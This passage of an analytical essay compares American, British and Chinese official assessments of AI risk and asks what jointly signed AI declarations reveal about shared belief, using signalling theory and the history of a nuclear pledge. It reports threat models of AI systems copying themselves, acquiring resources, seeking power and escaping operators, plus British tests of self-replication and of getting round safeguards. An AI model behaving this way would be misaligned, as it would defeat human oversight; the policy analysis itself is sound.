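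Intelligence analysts normally say how likely they think something is. In the same report, they judged that foreign hackers would "almost certainly" continue their attacks and that Beijing "probably" would keep seeking unification with Taiwan without a war. But the report's statement on loss of control, the most official American one on the subject, gives no likelihood, and neither does the Bletchley Declaration. "It is essential" is advice, so it does not show whether the analysts thought the danger remote or close.

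The agencies have a partial excuse, because their report is about threats "primarily during the next year". An analyst could worry a great deal about AI in the 2030s and still leave it out. But in the same report they project that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, so they do look further ahead when they think a threat deserves it.

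The American assessment is much more specific about China, which it calls "the most capable competitor" in AI. It says that Chinese progress is challenging American economic competitiveness and national security, and that being first gives the United States an advantage worth keeping. Most of the section is about this competition and the chips it depends on.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared the assessment with those of the two previous years and found that AI had become far more prominent. The article explains that the agencies treated AI less as a threat in its own right than as a force that shapes other threats, so its headline goes too far. AI is not on the agencies' list of top concerns for the American homeland, which consists of organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and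 weapons of mass destruction.

### Two dangers missing from the 2026 assessment

The first is misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors. The sections on terrorism and on weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI. The agencies warn that advances in biotechnology, including bioinformatics and gene editing, could lead to new biological threats or accidental releases of pathogens, but they do not say that a chatbot might help an amateur use those advances.

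Yet two months later, in May 2026, Bessent announced the planned protocol with Beijing to keep AI models away from non-state actors. A reader of the agencies' public report would not have expected misuse by non-state actors to be the first AI danger the administration took up with China. Perhaps the agencies covered the subject in their classified work, or the Treasury was more worried about it than they were. American officials may also have chosen it for the talks partly because Beijing could agree to it.

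At the Senate hearing on the report, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, did describe misuse of AI. Defense One reported that she cited a data-extortion operation of August 2025, in which the perpetrators used an AI tool against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, and said it was a sign of what was to come. The outlet called the operation China-run.

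The second missing danger is disinformation, which American officials discussed at length in 2024. Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, told senators that Russia was using AI in its influence operations about Ukraine, and another official warned that AI would make it cheaper to interfere in elections. The 2025 assessment still included Chinese and Russian examples, but Defense One reported that neither the assessment nor the hearing in 2026 meaningfully mentioned the subject.

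Nothing suggests that AI-made disinformation had stopped. Defense One linked the topic's absence to the Trump administration's broader campaign against official efforts to counter misinformation. The AI Action Plan fits this explanation, because it ordered the government's standards institute to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk management guide. The Paris statement had touched on similar subjects, so the administration's domestic documents support reports that it disliked the statement's politics.

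National assessments are an imperfect check on joint texts, because a new government can remove mention of a danger from its own documents for political reasons, just as diplomats can remove it from a declaration.

### Britain's planners and testers

In Britain's National Risk Register, officials score emergencies such as pandemics, floods and power cuts for likelihood and impact, but they do not score AI separately. In the edition of August 2023, three months before Bletchley, they listed AI among the "chronic" risks, which build up slowly. They said AI might, for example, increase disinformation and reduce economic competitiveness. The government later moved chronic risks into a separate analysis, published in July 2025, which also has an entry for AI.

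While Rishi Sunak's officials were preparing to ask other countries to accept the word "catastrophic", the government's own disaster planners had described the risk in much milder terms. The government closed part of this gap in October 2023 with a discussion paper on frontier AI for the summit's participants. The paper included a section on loss of control, which described two ways it could happen. People might hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems because competitors were doing so, until they could no longer take those decisions back. Or future systems might act to reduce human control. The first could happen without any AI system misbehaving, and none of the joint texts from Bletchley to New Delhi describes it.

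Since then, most of the detail has come from the AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 summarised two years of tests on more than 30 models. To measure the risk of loss of control, the institute tested for the abilities a system would need to escape its operators. One set of tests covers the steps of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's files to another machine. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

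These were simplified tasks in a controlled setting, and the institute did not conclude that any model could copy itself across the real internet. The ability to do these tasks also does not show that a model is inclined to do them. Still, this is an official British finding about the behaviour described in paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement, and it includes figures that can be checked against later tests. The American threat assessments contain no comparable finding.

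The institute gives at least as much attention to misuse. It tests whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or work with dangerous chemicals and organisms, and it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested. Rival states play a small part in this work. The National Security Strategy of June 2025 gives them far more prominence and treats AI mainly as a technology Britain needs to keep up with its competitors.

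### China's governance frameworks

China's AI Safety Governance Framework probably describes loss of control more explicitly than any other official document from the three countries. TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, published it in September 2024 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework divides risks into those that come from the technology itself, such as models that nobody can explain, and those that come from its uses.

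Near the end of the second list, the committee warned that AI might one day become uncontrollable. It said a system could acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. China had not joined the Seoul statement four months earlier, but the committee described these dangers in stronger terms than the ministers in Seoul had used. This makes it less likely that China stayed out because it found such ideas too speculative.

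The passage is short, however, and the framework isn't binding. Most of it covers more ordinary matters, including biased output, leaked data, fraud, and content that threatens social stability. The committee also warned that AI could make it easier for untrained people to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Another entry concerns the United States without naming it. Among the risks of AI systems themselves, the committee listed the possibility that some countries would use export restrictions to disrupt the supply chain. The Chinese framework thus counts as an AI safety risk the kind of chip controls that American officials regard as protection against a dangerous rival. This is easier to write in Chinese than in English because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

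The committee published version 2.0 in September 2025. Loss of control now appears in the opening governing principles as well as in the list of risks, and the committee added a third category for wider effects on society, such as changes in employment and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. The expanded discussion of weapons also uses the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, but there it refers to the risk that the authorities lose control of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A Chinese and an American official could therefore discuss "loss of control" while one meant a model that disobeys and the other meant a model that gives weapons knowledge to a terrorist.

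China's more senior bodies wrote less about the dangers of AI. In February 2025 the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, revised the national emergency plan and added AI safety to the matters officials must prepare for. The plan mentions it only briefly and doesn't describe what an AI emergency would look like. In April, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that AI brought risks and challenges the country had not faced before, and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

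The State Council's May 2025 white paper on national security covers much more than AI. It starts from Xi's "holistic" concept of security, which puts political security first, above all the position of the Communist Party. AI is one of many fields in which the state is supposed to protect both development and security. Like Washington's most senior security document, the white paper devotes more words to the rival power than to AI.

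### The assessments compared

| Document | Is loss of control named? | By what mechanism? | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US threat assessment, 2025 | No | None | Rival states that use AI, above all China |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | No, but it covers unpredictable models and research on control | Nobody fully understands the models | Falling behind China; misuse for cyberattacks and weapons |
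| US threat assessment, 2026 | In one sentence, with a second on "AI autonomy" | None | China's progress in AI |
| UK National Risk Register, 2023 | No | None | Disinformation and lost competitiveness |
| UK discussion paper, 2023 | Yes, in its own section | People hand over decisions, or systems resist control | The technology and its misuse |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Yes, as a subject of tests | Self-replication and related abilities | The technology and its misuse |
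| China's framework, 2024 | Yes, near the end of a long list | Systems copy themselves, gain resources and seek power | The technology and its misuse; foreign export controls |
| China's framework 2.0, 2025 | Yes, also as a governing principle | Much the same | The technology, its misuse and its social effects |
| China's emergency plan, 2025 | No, only AI safety in general | None | Not specified |

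### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the Bletchley participants agreed to support, is the closest thing to a joint assessment. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it and provided the staff, who work within the AI Security Institute. Around 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, each nominated a member of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD.

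Bengio's team sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" effects such as job losses, and put loss of control under malfunctions. They largely agreed that the AI of the time could not cause loss of control, but they recorded wide disagreement about future AI and did not try to average the opinions. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it serious enough to deserve attention.

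A government did not accept the report's findings by nominating a panel member. The panel commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided on the content, and the report carries a notice that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so each has had the chance to object to any sentence. No government went through the AI report in this way. China's nomination shows that its government wanted an expert on the panel, and perhaps early access to the drafts.

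The procedure also had the advantage that no delegation could veto a sentence, so the writers could describe the disagreement about loss of control. The diplomats at Bletchley had obscured that disagreement with the word "potential".

The second edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain and China but not the United States, had again nominated experts. According to press reports, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back this edition. The Biden administration had made the nomination for the first edition, which came out days after Trump took office, so the Trump administration had never supported the report.

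Whether a government nominates an expert to the report doesn't show whether it agrees with the findings. The American administration disliked international AI forums, as Kratsios made clear in New Delhi later that month, so it had an obvious reason to avoid a scientific report that grew out of a safety summit. Yet about six weeks after the second edition, the administration's own intelligence agencies accepted one of the forum's main concerns, writing in a single sentence that humans must keep control of the machines.

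### Where the official views overlap, and where they part

The three governments have fairly similar views on misuse. British testers, the Chinese committee and the AI Action Plan all treat cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as dangers that advanced AI could make worse, though the 2026 threat assessment is an exception. Officials in all three countries have also written that people do not fully understand these systems.

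All three governments also want people to keep control of AI, but only Britain and China have published an account of how a system might escape it. Britain has come closest to measuring the danger, while the Chinese committee describes it vividly but gives no estimate or timescale.

The assessments differ most in how they treat rival states. American officials put China's progress at the centre of theirs, while the Chinese committee listed foreign export controls among the hazards of AI. So the American and Chinese governments each count part of the other's AI policy as a danger. Britain's testers mostly leave China out of their assessments, but its security strategists include it.

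Some of the largest differences in these assessments are within governments. In Britain and China, technical bodies have described loss of control in detail, while the officials who rank national dangers have given it a line or left it out. The split is weaker in the United States, where the Action Plan assigned research on control to DARPA and CAISI while the intelligence agencies wrote mainly about China. Engineers from TC260 and the AI Security Institute could probably agree on a list of dangerous behaviours more quickly than either could persuade their own security officials to rank those behaviours alongside a hostile power. The United States and China have so far left their AI talks to a treasury secretary and a vice-premier.

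## What a shared signature shows about shared belief

A government's endorsement of a warning about AI is evidence that it believes the warning only if it would have been less likely to endorse it if it did not believe it. American, British and Chinese officials rank the dangers differently in their own documents, yet their governments have endorsed several of the same texts. The strength of those endorsements as evidence of shared belief depends largely on what the governments gave up or risked by making them.

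### The cases side by side

In this table, "cost" means what a government would have to do, reveal or give up if it took the text seriously. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Text | Harm named | Loss of control named? | US and China | Cost of endorsing | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Misuse; "catastrophic" harm | In part, as "issues of control" | Both in | Very low | International AI Safety Report |
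| Two UN resolutions, 2024 | Accidents, malicious actors; "potential risks" | No | Both in | Very low | No clear change in either government's conduct |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; systems that deceive or copy themselves | Yes | US in, China out | Low, but higher for countries with leading AI companies | Talks on thresholds, but no public government proposals before Paris |
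| Lima, 2024 | None, only a rule that humans decide on nuclear use | No | Both in | Very low | A UN resolution quoted it; neither government voted for that resolution |
| Paris, 2025 | Risks to information integrity | No | US out, China in | Low | An AI platform with nine founding members |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Errors and intrusions that could lead to nuclear use | In part | US against, China abstained | Moderate | A place on the 2026 agenda |
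| New Delhi, 2026 | None specific | No | Both in | Very low | Voluntary schemes |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Misuse by non-state actors, in the American account | No | Both in | Very low | A first session in September |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | AI incidents | By implication | Both in | Low to agree, high to use | No public rules on staffing or alerts by mid-November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI in military decisions, in the American account | Only as a general need for human control | Separate accounts | Very low | Nothing public by 4 December |

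The United States and China endorsed the same texts almost only where doing so required very little of them. China did not endorse the one text that describes how a system might escape its operators, and neither government supported the UN resolution that asked nuclear powers to publish their policies. The incident channel is a partial exception, because it will require something of them once either side uses it.

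Most of the statements that rival governments sign together commit them to little. This is to be expected whether or not they agree about the danger, because such statements are easier to agree on. These are also the statements that reveal least about what the governments believe.

### Why rivals' warnings tend to be vague

Cheap talk can still convey information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver whose response affects them both. They found that the sender is believed only if he is vague. He divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The more similar the two sides' preferences are, the more information he can convey.

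Suppose American officials privately rate the danger of advanced AI from 0 to 100, and every rating is equally likely beforehand. Chinese officials, who don't know the rating, will take as many precautions as they think the danger deserves. Precautions slow China down, so the Americans would like China to take 5 points more precaution than the danger deserves. Each side minds too much precaution, by its own standard, as much as too little.

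If the Americans announced exact numbers, they would be tempted to exaggerate, and the Chinese would discount whatever they heard. The Americans could credibly convey at most whether the number was low (below about 13), medium (about 13 to 47) or high (above 47). If they wanted at least 25 extra points of precaution, the Chinese would learn nothing from what they said.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, a sender can reveal everything when its interests match the receiver's and nothing when they are directly opposed.

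American and Chinese interests are far apart on how fast each country should develop AI, because each gains if the other slows down. Their interests are much closer on preventing a war that starts because someone mistakes a runaway AI agent for an attack. Beijing therefore has more reason to believe an American statement about such accidents than an American statement that AI in general is dangerous.

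The model fits a summit only loosely. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU agreed on the wording together, so some of the vagueness came from the need to satisfy everyone. Lying can also have consequences for a government. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable claims at the other. A minister who endorsed the word "catastrophic" and was later caught calling the idea nonsense would suffer some embarrassment. But the Bletchley governments claimed only that there was "potential" for catastrophe, and few ministers would have to contradict that in public.

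### How far a signature should move an estimate

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate the size of the change if we assign probabilities. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain government takes loss of control seriously. He believes it would sign a declaration with probability 0.95 if it does and 0.80 if it does not, since signing is cheap and pleases the host. The government signs. The chance that it takes the danger seriously is now

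(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 0.34

The signature has raised the estimate from 30% to about 34%.

Suppose the same government instead does something expensive, which it would do with probability 0.40 if it took the danger seriously and 0.05 if it did not. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.12 / 0.155, or about 77%, that it takes the danger seriously.

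| What the government does | Probability if it takes the danger seriously | Probability if it does not | New estimate, starting from 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% |
| Refuses to sign | 0.05 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Takes the costly step | 0.40 | 0.05 | 77% |
| Does not take the costly step | 0.60 | 0.95 | 21% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities in each row, which is about 1.2 for signing and 8 for the costly step. A government that took the danger seriously would still probably not take the costly step, so not taking it lowers the estimate only to 21%.

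With these numbers, it would take about twelve signatures to match the evidence from one step that demands a real sacrifice. Even that overstates the value of signatures, because the calculation assumes that each one is independent evidence. A government that signs one text to be agreeable, when the text demands little of it, will probably sign the next for the same reason. China's endorsements at Bletchley, at the UN and in New Delhi are therefore weaker evidence together than the calculation suggests.

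Someone could reasonably choose different numbers. If a government hated the word "catastrophic" and had a 0.40 probability of signing the Bletchley Declaration without believing the claim, its signature would raise the probability that it believed the claim from 30% to about 50%. China had not used the word in its own initiative two weeks earlier, so its endorsement probably deserves a little more weight than the 0.80 figure gives it. How much more depends on how awkward it would have been for Wu Zhaohui to attend without China endorsing the declaration, which outsiders don't know.

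### Acts that cost something

The standard account of costly signals, Fearon's (1997) *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, comes from research on military crises and distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by spending in advance, for example on mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public threat or promise that will lose them support at home if they don't follow through. In his model leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he noted that this logic does not seem to hold in every real case.

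Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base, fall due in the future whatever happens. Reducible costs are paid now, but a government can recover them if it keeps its word. A national laboratory for testing AI models could involve several of these: the building is a sunk cost, the salaries are installments, and the government gets some of the value of its spending only if it tests models.

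Quek also ran experiments on how credible people found each kind. For all except reducible costs, low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones, and only high costs raised credibility. If this holds for AI diplomacy, small gestures like naming a contact official for the incident channel may not make the announcement any more credible.

Some evidence suggests that politicians respond to costly signals too. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested members of the Israeli parliament and found that both of Fearon's kinds of signal affected how resolute they judged a leader to be. Resolve in a crisis is different from belief about a technology, but applying this research to AI seems fair as long as a government's beliefs about the danger affect what it is willing to give up.

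Cost alone is not enough. The American restrictions on AI chips cost American companies sales, and Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. But a government that wanted only to stay ahead of China would impose them as readily as one that feared runaway AI, so they barely help to tell the two apart. Several other acts would be more informative:

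- **Testing for loss of control at public expense.** Britain already does this. A government worried only about terrorists would have little reason to pay for tests of whether a model can copy itself to another machine. The cost is small for a state, but this is probably the best existing example.
- **Requiring companies to report serious incidents.** The incident channel can hardly work without such rules, but a government might also adopt them because of ordinary hacking, so they would be moderately good evidence.
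- **Warning a rival about one's own failure.** A government that told its rival that an agent from one of its own companies had escaped would reveal a weakness and risk being blamed. There is no public sign that Washington or Beijing has done this.
- **Ordering a leading company to delay a model while foreign competitors carry on.** This would be very hard to explain without real fear, unless the government had some other quarrel with the company.

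CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the idea of costly signals to AI policy. It describes a credible signal as a pledge that policymakers will suffer political, reputational or financial harm for abandoning. The September agreement on an incident channel is a weak signal by this standard. Few American voters would notice if the channel fell into disuse, and Xi faces no election, though party colleagues might hold a public failure against him.

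A government takes part in an AI summit simply by sending a delegation, and it loses little by ignoring the closing text. An organisation with rules could make that loss larger. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treated commitments and costly signals as two of the main ways such institutions might affect what states do.

### What a refusal reveals

In the invented example, an observer learns much more from a refusal than from a signature, because almost everyone signs. A refusal lowers the estimate from 30% to 10%.

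But that calculation works only if governments that take the danger seriously refuse less often than others, which is doubtful for the real texts. Britain objected that the Paris statement did not deal sufficiently with hard questions of national security. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, which is very worried about AI, asked countries not to sign it. If worried governments were as likely as unworried ones to refuse such a weak text, a refusal should not change the estimate, and if they were more likely to refuse, a refusal should raise it.

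China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement shows the risk of inferring a country's beliefs from a missing signature. An observer who applied the 10% figure to China in May 2024 would have had reason to doubt it by September, when a Chinese standards committee described loss of control in stronger terms than the ministers had.

A government's refusals are better evidence than its signatures of which provisions it finds hard to accept. Judging by their records, the Trump administration objects most to global governance, and China to broad rules on nuclear command.

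### What declarations can do without proving belief

A declaration can be useful even if nobody can tell what its endorsers think.

Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters when people want to act only if others do too. Two governments might both worry about runaway AI and still do nothing, because each expects the other to see any proposal as weakness or a trick. After Bletchley, a Chinese official who suggested talks on the subject could point to a sentence that both governments had publicly endorsed, and could be sure the Americans knew about it. Only the endorsement had become common knowledge, since neither side could see what the other believed, but that may be enough to start a conversation.

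The governments at Bletchley also gave officials some shared vocabulary. Companies adopted the term "frontier AI" from the Bletchley declaration in their promises in Seoul and New Delhi, and the White House used it in the AI Action Plan. The term has spread further than the concerns that first came with it. One of the companies' "frontier" promises in New Delhi, for example, was about jobs and productivity.

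Declarations can also give officials a mandate. At Bletchley, the participants agreed to support a scientific report, and British civil servants could then spend money and time on it. Staff organising the OECD's session on thresholds could cite what ministers had written in Seoul. Neither the report nor the session required the governments to agree on how likely a catastrophe was, though the report may eventually help them do so.

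Whether declarations make denial harder is less clear. Michael Kratsios dismissed "speculative risks" in New Delhi a little over two years after the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm. He worked for a different president and faced no obvious consequences for the change. A declaration probably restrains the officials who negotiated it more than it restrains their successors.

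### One nuclear sentence from 1985 to 2026

In Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Governments have been repeating that sentence for four decades, which is long enough to see whether such statements outlast the leaders who made them and change what states do.

Reagan had used the sentence before. The Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019) dates his first use to a speech in the Japanese parliament in November 1983, but Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes it from April 1982, when the administration was trying to calm a large antinuclear movement. That timing could suggest public relations, but a former American official recalled, in an oral history from ADST, which collects diplomats' memories, that Reagan "really did believe" it. He could have been both sincere and under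 pressure, and nobody could have known his motives from the sentence alone.

The Geneva text contained much more than that sentence. In the version published by the Reagan Library (1985), the two leaders also promised not to seek military superiority, agreed to speed up their arms negotiations, and supported the principle of halving their nuclear arsenals. They wanted negotiators to settle how to verify any agreement. They asked experts to study the idea of centres for reducing nuclear risk, which the two countries agreed to set up less than two years later.

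In December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles and allowed inspections on each other's territory. Their joint summit statement repeated the sentence from Geneva, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement* (1987). Twenty years after Geneva, Gorbachev said that the sentence "was not merely a declaration", because it led logically to a real effort to cut nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought* also credits the sentence with helping to make the treaties possible.

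This overstates the sentence's influence on the treaties. The Geneva text refers to an agreement of January 1985 that had already set the aims of the negotiations, and the talks opened that March, eight months before the leaders endorsed the sentence. It is more likely that the leaders endorsed the sentence and pushed for the treaties because they wanted reductions. The sentence may still have helped them explain the policy to sceptics at home.

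The later history supports this. By the 2010s, Russia and the United States seemed unwilling to repeat the sentence, which concerned experts, according to the European Leadership Network's *The P5 affirm that a nuclear war cannot be won*. Their reluctance was more telling than most of the refusals over AI, because the sentence required nothing of them and both had endorsed it before.

Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin repeated it in June 2021. On 3 January 2022, China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States affirmed it together for the first time. The five also declared in The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022) that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", and said they intended to prevent an arms race. Russia had proposed the statement, according to PIR Center's *Nuclear war to prevent, arms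 race to avoid* (2022), which cites the Russian foreign ministry.

About 100,000 Russian troops were then at Ukraine's border, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Security Council Members Pledge to Avoid Nuclear War*. Russia invaded in February, and three days later Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert. He had not strictly broken the pledge, since he had not fought a nuclear war, but he had used the fear of nuclear war within eight weeks of endorsing the pledge.

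In their *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* (Moniz and Nunn, 2022), the two former American officials welcomed the text as a foundation but said that leaders still had to instruct their governments. In 1985 the leaders had agreed on next steps for their negotiators, whereas the five governments of 2022 mostly expressed intentions. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association titled his comment *On Nuclear Weapons, Actions Belie Reassuring Words* (Kimball, 2022).

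Conduct did not improve afterwards. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). The Pentagon estimates that China will have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade (cited in Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*).

Trump, Xi and Putin nevertheless reaffirmed the sentence in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without giving a date. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball called the reaffirmation "positive" but said "we need much more than rhetoric".

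The words have outlasted Reagan, Gorbachev and the Soviet Union, but governments have endorsed them before both disarmament and rearmament. The 1980s differed because the leaders paired the words with work they wanted done. Of the AI agreements, the incident channel is most like the Geneva plan for risk reduction centres, and the Lima sentence is most like the 2022 statement.

The Shenzhen nuclear text also bears on Bessent's claim about military AI. According to Ozimek, the three governments published nearly identical versions, which differ mainly in the order of the leaders' and countries' names. On the same day, American and Chinese officials were able to agree on a text and publish it, which makes the lack of any written rule on military AI harder to attribute to haste or to China's usual practice in writing readouts.

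### Convergence, diplomacy or agreement on misuse

Rishi Sunak's government took the Bletchley Declaration as a sign of convergence, announcing "shared agreement and responsibility" on the risks in a passage McCarron quotes in *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit*. Sunak's own claim that day was slightly more cautious. He said the greatest AI powers agreed on "the urgency behind understanding the risks of AI", the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade reported. Governments can agree that they urgently need to understand the risks while expecting to find quite different ones. Hall and Ray went further than Sunak, concluding that countries across the ideological spectrum were worried.

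The table gives little support to the idea that governments have been converging since Bletchley. If they had been, the United States and China would probably have signed something more specific or more demanding together by 2026. Instead they signed milder summit texts, and then an incident agreement whose working rules were still not public two months later. The Chinese framework and the British tests are better evidence of convergence than the signatures, but they show similar concerns among technical bodies more than among leaders.

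Bill Drexel holds the opposite view, that the larger contest between the two powers matters more than their joint texts. Jake Sullivan's account of Lima gives this view some support from the American side, since he did not think the danger was imminent. Most of the rows in the table also fit this view, because a government with no fear of AI could have endorsed the UN resolutions, the Lima sentence and the New Delhi declaration for purely diplomatic reasons.

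Drexel's argument shows that governments could have signed without believing in the dangers, but it doesn't follow that they did, because a frightened government would have signed the same texts. Hostility elsewhere doesn't settle the matter either. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasted the two presidents' approaches to governing AI, but two people can disagree about who should make the rules and still fear the same accident.

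The incident channel is the hardest case for Drexel's view. If the two governments had wanted only a friendly gesture, they could have added another sentence about human control, which would not have raised questions about who would answer calls on the channel. Chris McGuire, whose position is somewhere in between, told a panel that competition complicates any cooperation because China is close enough to believe it can catch up, but that talks could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. His position fits the table better than either stronger reading, partly because it claims less.

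The experts interviewed by VOA suggested that the two governments could show they were serious by exchanging information about recent incidents, safety practices and their assessments of the risks. This would require more of them than a declaration, since each side would have to reveal something. If the governments had already shared an assessment, they would have less need to start with such an exchange.

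A third possibility is that the United States and China agree about misuse and little else. Few analysts have argued this outright, but CSIS came close when it noted that Bletchley's discussion of cybersecurity focused on non-state actors. The May 2026 plan for a protocol on non-state actors fits this possibility well, as does the AI Action Plan, which covers misuse but not systems that deceive people.

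But this reading is too narrow for China and for the incident channel. China's own committee has written about systems that seek power, and the channel can also cover accidents that involve no terrorist. Both governments also accepted at Bletchley that catastrophic harm could be "unintentional".

The reading is also hard to test against China's signatures. The Seoul ministers' statement has the clearest passage on misuse in any of the summit texts, but it also has a passage on loss of control and a plan for common thresholds. China didn't sign it, and we can't tell from that which of the three it objected to. A text on misuse alone would be a better test. The protocol that Bessent announced in May could have been one, but neither government appears to have published it.
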